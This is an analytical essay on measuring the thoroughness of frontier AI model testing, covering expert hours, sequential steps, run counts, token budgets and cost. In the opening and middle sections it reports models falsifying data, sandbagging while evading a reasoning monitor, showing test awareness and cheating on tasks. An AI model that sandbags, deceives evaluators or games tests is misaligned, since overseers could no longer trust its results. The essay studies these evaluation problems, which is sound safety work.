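Ten weeks after that report, OpenAI released Astra, which fits the description. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, against 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence of either good or bad alignment, because Astra showed so much awareness of testing and the test period was so short. More days of testing would not have solved the problem of test awareness.

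OpenAI's own tests support the same conclusion. The company told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, and it broke rules less often than its predecessor in most of OpenAI's other tests, so the result isn't evidence that it hides anything of its own accord. But it does make a good score from a model like this harder to trust. OpenAI learned this by testing the model around the time of release, so such tests can reveal at least some of their own limits.

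Apollo proposes that outsiders examine the training run itself, starting with the least intrusive access. At first, the company could run outsiders' tests on its intermediate checkpoints and send back the results. Later, outsiders could inspect the training data to see whether the model was being rewarded for scheming. They could also review the company's log of decisions. If staff repeatedly respond to alarming reasoning by training on more pleasant examples, they may end up teaching the model to produce reassuring text.

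Letting outsiders assess a model during training puts some of a company's most valuable secrets at risk, including its training data and methods. Apollo suggests that outsiders work on the company's computers, with limits on how much they can copy out, but it concedes that this doesn't protect a secret that fits into a sentence or two. Companies also have little reason to open up their training to people without proven methods, and outsiders can't develop such methods without access. Apollo proposes practising on old training runs, whose secrets matter less. Apollo's best answer is to the objection about delay. A test of the final checkpoint holds up the release for as long as it lasts, whereas an assessment during training can run while training continues. Apollo has an interest in the outcome, since it plans to carry out these assessments itself.

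A company could reply that it already checks these things. OpenAI, for example, required Astra to pass its alignment evaluations before wider internal use, and it monitors all the training runs and tests in which the model uses tools. Apollo answers that outsiders can't verify such claims, and that a company's staff have little commercial reason to look for a problem that doesn't show in the product. If the worry is that a member of the public will use the model to build a weapon or break into a network, though, the final, released checkpoint is the right one to test, and more days with it can help.

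If a company never releases a model, nobody can count back from a release date to find out how long it was tested. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) discusses one such model, an internal Anthropic model called "Model 2". It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, two other Anthropic models.

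METR's proposal would cover such cases by assessing a company's internal use of AI, including whether its AI agents could do serious harm without being caught. UK AISI suggests testing a model in response to events, such as when it overtakes the previous best during training or when the company later connects it to new tools. The figures to ask for would then be the number of such events and how soon after each one the testers started work.

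## Converting days into expert hours and separating parallel from sequential work

A reader who knows what a stated duration covers and how many people did the testing can estimate the labour involved, but companies often leave out the team size. Hours are also a limited measure, because some steps in testing have to wait for earlier ones to finish, and forty people can't get through those much faster than three.

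### From days to hours

An expert hour is one hour of work by one qualified tester. The total for a test is the number of testers multiplied by the number of working days and by the hours each person worked per day. Three calendar weeks contain 15 working days, so a tester who spends eight hours a day on a model for that period contributes 120 expert hours. A tester with other duties who spends two hours a day on it contributes 30.

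The table converts days into expert hours for four exercises whose head counts are public. The Microsoft entry comes from miclchen's compilation. The hours are upper limits, calculated as if everyone worked full-time for the whole period.

| Exercise | People | Stated length | Hours if everyone worked full-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR inside Anthropic, March 2026 | 1 | Three weeks | 120 |
| Contracted biologists on GPT-5, 2025 | 19 | Ten days | 1,520 |
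| Apollo Research inside OpenAI, planned from November 2026 | 6 | Four months | About 4,200 |
| Microsoft's red team on GPT-5, 2025 | More than 70 | "Several weeks", taken here as three | About 8,400 |

Microsoft and METR tested for about equally long, but Microsoft's upper limit on expert hours is 70 times higher. The true ratio is probably smaller. *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025), an article on the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, reports that, according to OpenAI, over 400 outside testers and experts spent a total of more than 9,000 hours red-teaming GPT-5. That is about 22 hours each, or just under three working days. If the total includes Microsoft's people and they worked full-time for three weeks, they used about 8,400 of the 9,000 hours. The other 330 testers would then have had less than two hours each, which can't be right, since the 19 biologists alone had ten days.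 So either the total leaves Microsoft out or Microsoft's experts worked on GPT-5 only part-time.

Converting days into hours also shows that equating longer testing with deeper testing assumes a fixed team size. Charnock and colleagues make this assumption for the outside team because the EU's code of practice expects adequate staffing. They think such a team can, in one to three weeks, try basic prompts and standard attacks, borrow prompting techniques that others have shared, and run public benchmarks. They reserve longer periods for work such as debugging new tests and repeating runs often enough to get statistically reliable results.

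This comparison keeps the team the same size, so it can't separate the benefit of extra hours from the benefit of extra days. The items on the list differ in how much they depend on each. Repeating a test a hundred times mostly takes computing, so a better-equipped team could do it in the first week. Debugging a new test has to be done in sequence, because somebody has to run it, see how it fails, work out whether the model or the test was at fault, and run it again.

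### What an hour is worth

An hour from a professional hacker and an hour from a novice count the same in the table above, although they rarely produce the same results. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared people's own reports of their expertise with their scores in a "capture the flag" contest, where players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. Of the participants who reported expertise in neither AI nor such contests, 85% solved one challenge or none. Among those who knew AI well but had little contest experience, 91% solved more than one, and 64% reached intermediate or high scores. People strong in both generally scored highest.

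Knowledge of AI therefore made up for a good deal of missing security knowledge. The participants were using AI to attack other systems, though, which is somewhat different from testing an AI model. A public contest in which people attacked the AI agents themselves gave similar evidence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the organisers' paper, says a small number of skilled participants likely had a disproportionate influence on the results.

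Even among professionals, hours worked are a poor predictor of how many flaws someone finds. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes security professionals searching a real computer network for flaws. Each found between 3 and 13 valid flaws, and their active working time did not correlate with their success. The researchers counted people as active only if they had typed something within a three-minute window. This missed time when automated scans were running unattended, so a better measure might have shown some link.

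The professionals in that study found 49 different flaws between them. Apart from two that most of them spotted, nearly every flaw was found by only one or two people. This favours larger teams, since a team of three would probably have missed many of the 49. But the participants also kept submitting new flaws throughout the exercise, which suggests that they would have found more with more time.

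One way to adjust for expertise is to give specialists' hours more weight. Suppose two specialists and eight generalists each work 40 hours, and a specialist's hour is worth four of a generalist's. The team works 400 hours but produces the equivalent of 640 generalist hours, half of it from the two specialists. Replacing them with two more generalists would keep the total at 400 hours but cut output by more than a third. The weight of four is invented, and none of these studies provides a real one. Weighting also fails when a task needs knowledge that novices lack, because ten novices without that knowledge can't replace one specialist who has it.

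The value of an hour of testing also depends on the testers' instructions and resources. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on the risks of advanced AI, red-teaming results can change significantly with the team's make-up and instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the model's access to tools. The report also warns that flaws often go unnoticed, particularly when red teams have limited access or resources.

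*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts past exercises by length, number of participants, their expertise, and whether they worked alone or in teams. It classes a 2022 exercise by Ganguli and colleagues as one in which between 100 and 999 crowdworkers each worked alone for less than an hour. A few hundred hours of that work and a few hundred hours of work by virologists would look the same in a table of expert hours.

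### Two teams with nearly the same hours

Suppose one company has three people test a model for 60 working days, and another has forty people test a similar model for five. At eight hours a day, the three people work 1,440 hours in total and the forty work 1,600, so the five-day test is 11% larger when measured in hours.

Suppose each round of testing and fixing takes four days: one for the testers to find and confirm a problem, two for the company to change the model or its safeguards, and one to check the result. The three people have time for fifteen rounds, one after another, while the forty have time for one, with a day left over.

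The large team can put dozens of problems through its single round and cover many more risks, since different people tend to notice different things. But it has little time for problems that appear only after an earlier one is fixed. For example, a new filter may block one attack but not a variation of it, or may make the model refuse harmless requests. The large team would discover this on the fourth day and have one day to respond, whereas the small team could follow a chain of such problems for three months.

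The small team would also work less than its full 60 days if it had nothing to do while the company made its changes. Two days of waiting in every round could take up half its hours, but in practice the testers would probably use that time to look for the next problem.

### How far extra staff can shorten a test

A simple formula describes the limit on what more people can do:

T = S + W/N

The length of a test in working days is T = S + W/N, where S is the number of days of sequential work, W is the amount of divisible work in person-days, and N is the number of people. Sequential steps must wait for earlier steps, so extra people cannot shorten them. Computer scientists use nearly the same formula, Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program can run on several processors.

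A test with 10 days of sequential work and 200 person-days of divisible work would take five people 10 + 200/5 = 50 days and forty people 10 + 200/40 = 15 days. Eight times as many people finish only a little over three times as fast. Two hundred people would need 11 days, and no number of people could finish in fewer than 10.

The two teams from the last example would both fall short on this test. Forty people working for five days would provide the 200 person-days needed for all the divisible work, but they would get only halfway through the sequential steps. Three people working for 60 days could complete the sequential steps and then 150 person-days of the divisible work, leaving a quarter of it undone. A reader who had only the hours could not tell that the two tests were incomplete in different ways.

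The formula applies when the team can't start the divisible work until the sequential steps are finished. If the two can overlap completely, the test takes S or W/N days, whichever is larger. Five people would then need 40 days and forty people would need 10. Most real tests probably fall between these extremes, but the minimum is 10 days in both.

OpenAI's argument about automation fits this formula because automated tests reduce W, the divisible work. If automation cuts W from 200 person-days to 20, five people need 14 days instead of 50, so testing could plausibly become much shorter without becoming less thorough. Even if W fell to zero, the sequential steps would still take 10 days. To explain a fall from months to less than 10 days, a company would have to show that it had also shortened the sequential steps, started them before the measured testing period, or dropped some of them.

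Companies may well be able to shorten the sequential steps. An AI agent that reads a failed run overnight and proposes a repair by morning could make a four-day round much shorter, and a second agent could check the repair. S depends on the methods available, so a figure that was right for GPT-4 may be too high now. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that a company short of time could partly compensate by giving testers more information so they can interpret their results faster, but warn that testers with very little time won't be able to read and use much of it.

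The formula overstates how much large teams get done because it treats every new person as useful from the first day. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Newcomers need training, which takes up the time of the people who already know the work. People also have to keep each other informed, and the number of pairs grows quickly with team size, from 10 among five people to 780 among forty.

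Suppose each tester in the example also spends 1% of the day, about five minutes, keeping up with each colleague. In a team of five, everyone loses 4% of the day, and the test takes nearly 52 days instead of 50. In a team of forty, everyone loses 39%, and the test takes about 18 days instead of 15. With eighty people it takes about 22 days, longer than with forty. Managers can reduce the lost time by dividing the work into parts that need little discussion. Outside testers also take up the company's time, because its staff have to set up secure access and oversee the work. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to deal with the testers, a common practice in audits elsewhere.

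### Which parts of AI testing have to happen in order

A test made up of a thousand questions with an answer key can run almost entirely in parallel, because computers can submit all the questions at once. Several other kinds of testing include steps that must be done in sequence.

Some testing work has to be done in sequence, including learning how a new model behaves and improving the tools around it. METR's evaluation of o1-preview, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024, is a well-documented case. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, METR received an early version on 26 August, a smaller model called o1-mini on 28 August, and o1-preview on 3 September. METR stopped testing on 9 September, so it had five working days with o1-preview.

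METR tested the two models as agents that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, using a scaffold, the software that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results. With METR's basic scaffold, the models seemed to struggle to use tools and respond to the results. They were better than public models at writing a piece of code in one go, making sensible plans and suggesting corrections, so METR adapted the scaffold to these strengths, for instance by having the system generate several options at each step and choose among them. The resulting agents did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model of the time.

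A small amount of this work raised performance substantially. METR judged that only a small proportion of the remaining failures reflected a basic limitation of the model, and it believed that more computation or a little further training would have raised the results again. It said that the models had not exceeded the best public model, but that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". A test of dangerous abilities has to establish that upper limit, because a malicious user may have months to improve a scaffold.

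More testers would have helped METR to some extent, since several people could have tried different scaffolds at the same time. But each improvement came from seeing how the model failed with the previous version, so this work had to be done in sequence and could not start before the model arrived. When METR applied the same changes to other models, the effects were smaller and mixed, so a scaffold built earlier for an older model would not have produced these gains. On a set of AI research tasks, the slow connection to the model also made METR's comparisons imprecise, which extra staff could not have fixed.

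The early version did help, because it gave METR eight days to start learning before o1-preview arrived. Access to an early checkpoint doesn't shorten the sequential work, but it can let testers do some of it before the last few days ahead of a release. The decision period was still only three days. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, working from the company's own tests, rated o1-preview and o1-mini as low risk for model autonomy.

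The amount of sequential work varies from model to model. The research group Epoch AI republishes METR's time horizon estimates in *METR Time Horizons*, which notes that METR runs most models with the same standard scaffold but had to modify it slightly for o1 and o1-preview. These were OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering, so they behaved unlike their predecessors. A model that behaves much like the last one can be tested with the existing tools right away, so shortening its test does less harm. But testers find out which kind of model they have only after they begin.

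Long-running agent tasks also set a minimum test length. In tests of GPT-5.5, OpenAI had the model hunt for flaws in widely used software, including web browsers, in campaigns that ran for several days while staff supervised and redirected them. If a campaign takes three days, a five-day test leaves no time for a full second one that builds on the first. Extra staff can run more campaigns at the same time but can't make any of them finish sooner. More campaigns may not help much either, because OpenAI's system could already pursue many leads in parallel, and the company concluded that the model was held back mainly by poor judgement about which leads deserved more work.

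Laboratory studies with human participants can take months. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a study of whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The study took 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025.

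Someone who attended all 39 sessions spent 156 hours in the laboratory. Doubling the number of participants would have made the comparison between the groups more precise, but each person would still have needed the same number of sessions. Longer sessions might have saved some weeks, though many biological procedures include unavoidable waiting. The results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session. A study like this can't fit into a testing period of a few weeks, so its main use is as a baseline for judging later models.

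Some long studies with human participants can be shortened by running the work in parallel. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. In principle, forty people could have shared those questions and finished in about two weeks, if the researchers had been able to recruit them. The laboratory study lasted almost as long, at eight weeks, but it had to take about that long.

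Testers cannot check a fix until they receive it. UK AISI could not confirm that OpenAI had closed the jailbreak in GPT-5.5, because the version it received for checking had a configuration error. A hundred more red-teamers would not have helped, but with more days before the release, OpenAI could have sent a correct version.

Changes to the model can also make earlier results out of date. OpenAI tested a near-final version of o1-preview on hacking puzzles, with 12 attempts at each, and the model solved 26.7% of those at high-school level and 2.5% of those at professional level. The final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. Neither version came close to OpenAI's threshold for medium risk, so the difference didn't affect the rating. A change of that size could change the rating of a model closer to a threshold, and testers can measure it only once the final version exists.

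The order of tests can also add to the wait. UK AISI moves to a slower tier only when a quicker one gives a worrying result. By its published timings, if it waits for each round to finish, full expert red-teaming begins two to four weeks after the start and then takes several more weeks. This order saves expert effort on models that cause no concern, but it lengthens testing for the models that do. Starting the deeper work before the quick results are complete would save time but could waste some expert hours.

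### How Covid-19 vaccine trials saved time

In 2020, vaccine developers took that kind of risk on a very large scale. Vaccines normally go through three phases of human trials in sequence, from a small group to tens of thousands of people, which often takes years. Pfizer and BioNTech instead combined the three phases into a single trial, and Moderna began its third phase in July 2020 while still following the volunteers from its second. Manufacturers also produced doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and would have had to throw the doses away if the vaccines had failed. The companies saved time mostly by overlapping steps that are usually done one after another.

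Large numbers of volunteers sped up another part of the work. To find out whether a vaccine prevents disease, researchers compare infections in people who received it with those in people who received a placebo, and they need enough infections for the difference to be clear. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people and planned their final analysis for when 164 of them had fallen ill. At a given infection rate, doubling the number of volunteers halves the time needed to reach that many cases, so this work is divisible, like W in the formula.

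The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept one step that adding volunteers could not speed up. In October 2020, it told manufacturers that it expected at least half of trial participants to have at least two months of safety follow-up after their final dose before it would consider emergency authorisation. Pfizer and BioNTech announced on 9 November that their vaccine appeared to be more than 90% effective, but they had to wait for the safety data before applying on 20 November. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December.

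The regulator chose two months because past experience with vaccines suggested that most side effects appear within about six weeks of a dose. AI testers have no equally regular pattern. Their known discoveries have come as early as six hours into the work, for GPT-5.5, and as late as two months, for GPT-4.

Two months of follow-up also missed a side effect that more time would not have revealed, because the trial had too few young men. In the spring of 2021, after millions of people had received the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, doctors identified a rare inflammation of the heart, mainly in young men and usually within days of the second dose. Most of the trial's participants had already passed that point when the companies applied.

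## Counting test runs, tokens and compute

A test of an AI model can miss a rare failure because it has too few runs, just as the vaccine trials missed a rare side effect because they had too few of the people it affects. A run is one attempt by the model at one task. If a model fails once in a thousand runs, about 19 in 20 testers who each do fifty runs will see no failure. More days help only if the testers use them for more runs, and with enough computers they can do many runs in one day.

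### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails a test with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't affect another. The chance of a clean run is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. After n clean runs, a tester can ask how high p could be before such a record became implausible. Statisticians usually draw the line at a chance of 5%:

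(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent runs show no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Three hundred runs without a failure give a bound of 1%, and thirty thousand give a bound of 0.01%. A model that failed 1% of the time would have a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure, which is consistent with the 95% bound.

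Published tests often use far fewer runs than this. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max through three scenarios that gave it the chance to blackmail someone, leak information or let a man die. It ran each scenario ten times, and the model never took the harmful action. The approximation is too rough for ten runs, but the exact equation gives an upper bound of 26% on the rate of harmful action in each scenario. METR acknowledged that its sample was too small for confident conclusions. Apollo Research ran one task 10,000 times on GPT-6 Astra, and 17 of the runs ended in falsified data. With only 300 runs, Apollo would have had a 60% chance of seeing none.

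Thirty thousand ten-minute runs take 5,000 hours, or 208 days, if done one after another, and ten hours if 500 run at once. Both tests support the same bound of 0.01%, although the first takes about 500 times as long. In the terms of the formula for parallel work, almost all of the work can be done in parallel.

### When extra runs add little

The rule applies to independent runs, and runs of similar prompts are not independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 got the same result on every attempt for about two-thirds of these tasks, succeeding every time on about a third and failing every time on another third.

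A tester might collect 300 clean runs by giving a model ten prompts thirty times each. If the model always responds to a given prompt the same way, the tester has only ten independent observations, and the upper bound is 26% rather than 1%. If the responses vary from run to run, the bound lies between the two.

METR allows for related tasks when it calculates time horizons. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), it groups them into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. To estimate uncertainty, it repeatedly draws random samples of families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts at each task. New tasks reduce this uncertainty more than new attempts at old ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that expanding the suite from 170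 tasks to 228, and doubling the number that take a person eight hours or more, gave much narrower ranges of uncertainty for recent models.

The bound also holds only for the conditions of the test, as UK AISI found when it tested Astra with two sets of instructions. Results on one kind of task may not carry over to another. METR (2026) found that time horizons were similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

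A model may also recognise that it is in a test. METR expected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to recognise METR's own tasks as tests relatively easily, so it looked for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. An automated monitor flagged seven of 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. The monitor had earlier caught 79% of artificial examples of such reasoning, so it could have missed some real ones. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, more runs will measure its behaviour in tests more precisely without measuring how it behaves elsewhere. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) suggests responding to deliberate underperformance either by finding a way to elicit the model's real ability or by assuming a cautious upper estimate of it.

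Evaluators also have to decide whether runs in which the model cheated count as failures. METR used a monitor to search 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and reviewers confirmed 14. Marking those 14 as failures cut the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, whose estimate depended far more heavily on how cheating was treated, METR also tried discarding the cheating runs. That left no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting estimate of 71 hours had a 95% range of 13 to 11,400 hours.

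Finally, repeating a test does not reveal a problem that the test cannot trigger. METR found a gap in Anthropic's monitoring that no number of runs would have exposed unless a test happened to change the setting responsible.

### Experiments with token budgets

Two tests with the same number of runs can differ greatly in how much the model can do in each run. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a short word or part of a longer one. A token budget caps how many tokens the model can use in one run. An agent re-reads much of its earlier work at every step, so a long task can use millions of tokens. If the budget runs out before the model finishes, testers normally count the run as a failure.

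In March 2026 UK AISI and the security company Irregular published an experiment on how much an AI agent's budget affects its results. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each organisation ran some of its private hacking tasks on models released before and during November 2025. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, a turn being one step by the agent. Both used software that condenses a model's earlier work so that it can work for longer. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow, and older models gained less.

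In UK AISI's results, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. In the institute's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five percentage points per doubling. A tester who stopped at 2 million could wrongly judge such a model to be below a danger threshold. The institute warns that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to measure success rates precisely.

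*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the pattern extends beyond hacking. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic were given the same software and instructions on five sets of tasks, with ten attempts per task. In half of the attempts, the model was told whether each answer it submitted was right. The table compares the six models' average scores at budgets typical of published tests with their average scores at much larger budgets. Where published budgets vary, the gain is measured from the highest.

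| Set of tasks | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
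| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied a good deal between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains in software were small because testers in that field already allow large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which describes the same research, starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports a rise of about 25% on software tasks by 10 million. On the medical questions, all six models had stopped improving within the small budget that testers typically allow, so more tokens would not have helped.

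On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit further answers raised its score by 25.2 points when it was told whether each one was right, and by 9.3 points when it was not. The gain from feedback is especially relevant to hacking, because an attacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked. UK AISI's hacking tasks gave models the same kind of feedback, and all ten models it tested on its main set were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

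A cap on tokens affects the longest tasks most. UK AISI found that the compute an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time the task would take a skilled person. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' estimated hacking time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since UK AISI says the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours. UK AISI requires an 80% success rate for its time horizons, which is stricter than METR's standard.

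METR found contrary evidence for software tasks. It had limited GPT-5 to 16 million tokens per attempt and Claude Opus 4.5 to 8 million. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) checked whether these limits had held the models back. It used the completed runs to calculate the score each model would have had at every smaller limit, counting any run still unfinished at that point as a failure. If a limit is too low, the score should still be rising at that limit.

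METR was worried about only one combination, Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. It ran that combination again with 32 million tokens, four times the original budget, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. The evidence that GPT-5 had enough tokens is weaker, since it rests on the shape of the curve. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also had 32 million tokens, partly because a quirk in OpenAI's interface made METR's software use more tokens for each action. Its performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens.

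Testers have sometimes set limits for reasons that no longer applied to later models. METR originally allowed 2 million tokens because agents' performance at the time seemed to level off well before that. A reader asked whether o3 had scored better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet partly because it had 16 million tokens to Claude's 2 million. Sato, a METR staff member, mostly doubted that more tokens would have helped but said the choice of 2 million was "possibly outdated by now".

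UK AISI knows that its cap of 2.5 million tokens is low but keeps it for its regular reports on hacking. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the institute does this because the cap keeps results comparable between models, and because without it the newest models succeed so often that time horizons become impossible to calculate. A low cap can therefore be sensible for following a trend but misleading for judging what a well-funded attacker could do with a model.

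### Why a capability score is a lower bound

A success proves that a model can do a task, but a model that fails may only have needed a larger budget, better tools or more attempts. A capability score is therefore a lower bound, and it means little unless the tester also states the budget.

OpenAI's framework describes any one-time effort to elicit a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that a lower bound is of little use when testing is meant to establish an upper bound. The objection is fair when a company wants to show that a model is below a danger threshold, but a lower bound is enough to show that a model has crossed one.

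Testers can get closer to an upper bound by raising the budget until the score stops improving. McFadyen and colleagues consider the score nearly flat when ten times as many tokens would add less than one percentage point. But METR (2026) notes that this method gives no well-defined answer if the score never levels off. Even after the score levels off, better software around the model may raise it again, so the plateau is the limit of only one way of using the model.

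Testers can also consider what an attacker could afford. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs $10 and one in twenty works, a success costs $200. Cost per success is high at very small budgets, because almost every attempt fails, and rises again at very large ones, because the extra tokens go into attempts that have already gone wrong. Testers can look for the budget in between where cost per success is lowest. The result will soon be out of date if tokens get cheaper.

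### What large evaluations cost

At UK AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At $10 each, the 300 failure-free runs needed to conclude that a failure rate is below 1% would cost $3,000, and the 30,000 needed for 0.01% would cost $300,000. Running them in parallel would shorten the testing without reducing the total cost.

Broad comparisons of models cost similar amounts. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine sets of tasks. Each run cost less than $2, but the leaderboard ran each combination only once, and running each one eight times would cost about $320,000. Repeats matter because agents are unreliable. On one set of customer service tasks, performance fell from 60% on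 a single run to 25% when an agent had to succeed on all eight runs.

Testing whether a model can do research costs even more. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 for one pass, or $475 a paper. Three hundred attempts at tasks like these would cost more than $140,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a METR study that allowed six models to spend up to $10,000 on a single research task. Testers can afford only a few runs at these prices, so the tests closest to real work provide the least statistical evidence about rare failures.

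Spending is no more reliable than days as a measure of thoroughness. On a set of web-browsing tasks, one agent cost $1,577 and got 40% right, while another, using a different model, cost $171 and got 42%. High prices do limit who can check a company's results. According to Hugging Face, academic groups, AI safety institutes and journalists who want to test the most capable agents now run out of money before they reach the limits of their technical skill.

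### Execution time and calendar time

Software engineers had a similar argument about measuring testing in days. *A Theory of Software Reliability and Its Application* (1975), by John Musa, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, proposed measuring it instead in execution time, the time a processor spends running the program. A week of testing might include two hours of execution or a hundred, and a fault can cause a failure only while the program is running.

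Musa's basic model assumes that programmers fix each fault after it causes a failure, so that failures become rarer as testing goes on:

λ(τ) = λ₀ × e^(−λ₀τ/ν₀)

Here τ is the execution time so far, λ(τ) is the number of failures per hour at that point, λ₀ is the number per hour at the start, and ν₀ is the total number of failures that unlimited testing would reveal. Take a program that starts with ten failures an hour and would fail 100 times in all. After 23 hours it has failed about 90 times and is failing about once an hour. After another 23 hours it has failed about nine more times and is failing about once every ten hours.

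Musa then converted execution time into calendar time by finding which resource limited the work: the people who identify failures, the people who correct them, or the computers. Suppose each failure takes a programmer eight hours to correct, and the project has four programmers and one computer, all available eight hours a day. The 90 failures in the first stretch take 720 programmer-hours to correct, or 22.5 working days. The second stretch takes a little over three days, because few failures are left and the computer soon becomes the bottleneck. Both stretches contain the same 23 hours of execution, but judged by calendar time alone, the first would seem seven times as thorough.

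METR runs each task in its time-horizon suite six times, for about 1,000 runs in all, which in theory could finish in about a day. In practice the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. More computers would shorten only the runs themselves, because staff also have to set up access to the model, adapt the software around it, fix infrastructure when it breaks, repair some tasks, review possible cheating, and check that the token budget was large enough.

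Musa's formula for failures applies less well to AI models. It assumes that testers choose inputs in the proportions that users will, but an attacker looks for the rare input that works and then uses it repeatedly. It also assumes that someone notices each failure when it happens, but a wrong answer or hidden cheating may look like a success. Finally, it assumes that each correction removes a fault and leaves the rest of the program largely unchanged. Developers usually correct a model by training it further, which can change its behaviour on unrelated prompts, so testers who want the same bound for the new version have to start counting clean runs again.

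## Checking whether shorter testing has missed more

Hours, runs and tokens measure what testers put into a test. Learning whether shorter tests miss more requires comparing the lengths of many tests with the problems found afterwards, and no such comparison seems to exist for AI models. There are only a handful of individual cases, a count of how often companies visibly responded to outside findings, and an eighteen-year-old dispute over whether American regulators make worse decisions about drugs when a deadline is near.

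### What took two months to find in GPT-4

Critics most often cite a source who told the Financial Times in April 2025, as relayed by Windows Central, that dangerous abilities in GPT-4 were discovered two months into testing. They argue that if OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for only a few days, it would have released the model without knowing about those abilities.

The statement gives a point in time but not the amount of work done. For *OpenAI's red team*, published in the same newspaper two years earlier, Murgia (2023) spoke to more than a dozen of the 50 or so academics and other experts whom OpenAI had hired to attack GPT-4 over six months. Each expert spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model, so the whole team worked about 500 to 2,000 hours. GPT-5's outside red-teamers worked more than 9,000 hours, at least four and a half times as many.

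If GPT-4's red team spread its hours evenly, it did about 170 to 670 hours of testing in the first two months. Forty people working full-time could do 670 hours in just over two days. OpenAI's own staff were also testing, so the total was higher, but a discovery made two months into such thinly staffed testing doesn't prove that the same discovery needs two months.

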